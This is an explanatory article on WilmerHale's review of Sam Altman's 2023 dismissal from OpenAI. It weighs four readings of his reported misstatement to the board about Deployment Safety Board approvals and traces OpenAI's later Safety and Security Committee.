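After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. They concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the previous directors and Altman had led to the firing. They found that the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for not foreseeing the turmoil that followed and for not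 letting Altman respond to their concerns first.

The sentence in the summary that has mattered most states that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also rules out concerns about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners.

In May 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated WilmerHale's conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024).

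Toner's complaint was that Altman's wrong information had made it "basically impossible for the board to know how well those safety processes were working". Taylor answered a different claim, that the directors fired Altman because GPT-4 was dangerous, and did not say that the information had been accurate. If a finance director tells a board that the auditors have signed off three sets of accounts when they have signed off only one, the board has a serious complaint even if all three turn out to be sound. A false report about the DSB's approvals would likewise be a matter of candour, whether or not the enhancements were safe.

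WilmerHale's list of excluded concerns is consistent with this because it covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but not what Altman told the directors.

The summary's claim that the firing had nothing to do with product safety is still in some tension with McCauley's testimony, since she counted the India test and the missing safety expert among the directors' concerns. WilmerHale could have treated Altman's alleged silence about the test as a matter of trust. But the summary and the testimony are consistent only if "product safety" excludes whether a model went through its safety review and means something narrower, such as a fear that a particular product would hurt people.

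Mowshowitz thinks Altman deserved to be fired but agrees with OpenAI on this narrower point. He argues that Altman's allies invented the story of a revolt by safety activists, and that the directors fired Altman for ordinary misconduct as chief executive.

Critics of the review have mostly objected that OpenAI made so little of it public. Gerut noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. The review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's coverage of the New Yorker investigation. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the directors who had fired Altman demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving. He contrasted it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages.

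McCauley also doubted that Taylor could be impartial. In deposition extracts that Heath published, she said Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled that Taylor himself may have raised his many connections to Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary who had also joined the board. He said he was too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

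WilmerHale's lawyers were probably best placed to resolve the approvals episode. They could have asked Toner what she received and looked for the DSB's decisions among the 30,000 documents. They may have done both, but outsiders cannot tell without a written report.

### Four readings of the episode

The reported facts fit at least four explanations. Each would have left different records behind.

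| Reading | What would have happened | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | Altman knew that the DSB had approved one enhancement and told the directors it had approved three | A message giving Altman the DSB's real decision before the meeting, plus minutes of what he then said |
| Error passed on from staff | An employee wrongly told Altman that all three had approval | A briefing note, slide or email to Altman listing all three as approved |
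| Partial or expected approval | The DSB had approved the other two with conditions, or had signalled that it would | DSB minutes with the conditions, or approvals dated soon after the meeting |
| Misunderstanding by listeners | Altman said something weaker, such as that all three had gone to the DSB | A recording, detailed minutes or several directors' notes from the day |

The allegations that Altman misreported other people's decisions on other occasions make it more plausible that he lied here. But an executive who carelessly repeats what he hopes is true would leave much the same evidence as one who lies. Showing intent would require evidence that Altman knew what the DSB had decided, and none has become public. A lie would also have been risky, since any director could have exposed it by asking for the paperwork, although Altman may not have expected anyone to ask.

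A staff error would be unsurprising if the DSB was as new to its work and as loose in its methods as OpenAI's and Toner's statements suggest. But if Altman had repeated a colleague's mistake, he could easily have told Toner so when she found the discrepancy. He may have done so, and nobody has reported what he said to her.

A partial approval fits the features that the New Yorker reportedly named. The DSB could have let OpenAI try fine-tuning with a few chosen customers while withholding approval for a general release. An executive might sincerely call that "approved", and a director reading the paperwork might sincerely disagree. If the DSB had only indicated that approval was coming, Altman's statement would still have been untrue on the day he made it, but he would have been anticipating a decision rather than inventing one.

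Altman's remark about "misunderstandings" somewhat supports the last reading, although he was speaking about the whole conflict. Toner's reported request for documentation is evidence against it, because it suggests that she had heard a claim specific enough to check. McCauley's testimony is less helpful because she gave it more than two years after the meeting. By then the directors had discussed Altman's conduct at length, so Toner's memory of his words may have influenced hers.

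These explanations can also overlap. Staff might have given Altman an optimistic report, which he then presented to the directors as settled.

### From Toner's check to the firing

Altman stayed in his job for about eleven months after the December 2022 meeting, until his dismissal, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No known account describes a vote, a reprimand or a new reporting rule in response to what Toner found.

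The directors might have done nothing because they did not think the discrepancy was very serious. They may also have lacked the votes to act. By Mowshowitz's count, five of the nine directors were loyal to Altman at the time, not counting Sutskever. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that removing Altman had not been feasible before several directors left in 2023. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much the episode troubled Toner or anyone else.

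Over the following months, the outside directors came to suspect that Altman was trying to weaken their oversight. According to Heath, Toner testified that when Altman and Brockman proposed removing D'Angelo in April, they seemed to be "searching for an excuse" because he had become more active in governing the company. She also described Altman's plan to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return as a director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Altman dropped the idea.

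The directors then discovered that Altman owned the Startup Fund. Toner said this concerned them partly because he was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. She also testified that Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock over appointing an AI safety expert, generally proposing candidates with a commercial background instead.

The campaign to remove Altman began in earnest in the autumn. Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Sutskever and the three outside directors then discussed Altman's conduct, and one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever to collect screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo and sent it to the three as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

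The memo opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Murati had also complained to the board that Brockman, who reported to her, bypassed her and went to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she criticised this, Altman reportedly brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not take her feedback to the board.

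One section of the memo, about GPT-4 Turbo, was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Jason" was Jason Kwon. The parts of the memo discussed in the published deposition extracts do not mention the three enhancements, though the rest may.

Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to Kwon about this. He had relied on Murati, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". This weakens the directors' case, because so much of the evidence they saw that autumn came from one person. In the approvals episode, by contrast, a director had reportedly checked a statement made to the board and found it wrong, with no known help from Murati or Sutskever. That may have made the GPT-4 Turbo allegation easier to believe when the screenshots arrived, since Toner would already have had a reason to distrust what Altman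 said about the DSB, but no director has said so publicly.

The episode almost certainly did not trigger the firing. The firing came eleven months later, and the events of the autumn explain its timing much better. The episode probably did not create the first doubts about Altman either. Zilis testified that her first concern was ChatGPT's launch, a few weeks before the December meeting. Sutskever said that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so his doubts began at about the same time or earlier. Mowshowitz's summary traces Sutskever's doubts to a different grievance, Altman's promises to both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research.

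The episode may well have been an early cause of Toner's distrust, because she reportedly made the check. But she described the firing as a response to "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". McCauley called the approvals "a factor", alongside five other incidents. The episode is therefore best described as one item in a pattern, and the directors would probably have dismissed Altman without it, given everything else they believed by November 2023.

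### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors leading it, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to OpenAI (2024). Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and no longer listed Altman as a member.

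The committee has more power than Toner had in 2022. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had delayed releases. Not For Private Gain calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to carry out its oversight role.

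It is less clear what the committee's members see before they decide. OpenAI announced in 2024 that they would be "briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases". A briefing could include the underlying test results and signed decisions, or it could be a summary like the one Altman reportedly gave in December 2022. OpenAI's December 2023 plan would have sent an internal advisory group's reports straight to the board. But in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote only that the advisory group made recommendations to leadership and that the committee oversaw major releases. None of these descriptions shows that directors routinely receive the approval records themselves.

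The status of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses the most serious risks, is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it remains.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Heath reported that Christiano was among the experts OpenAI had considered as directors before Altman's firing, when the board could not agree on anyone. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".
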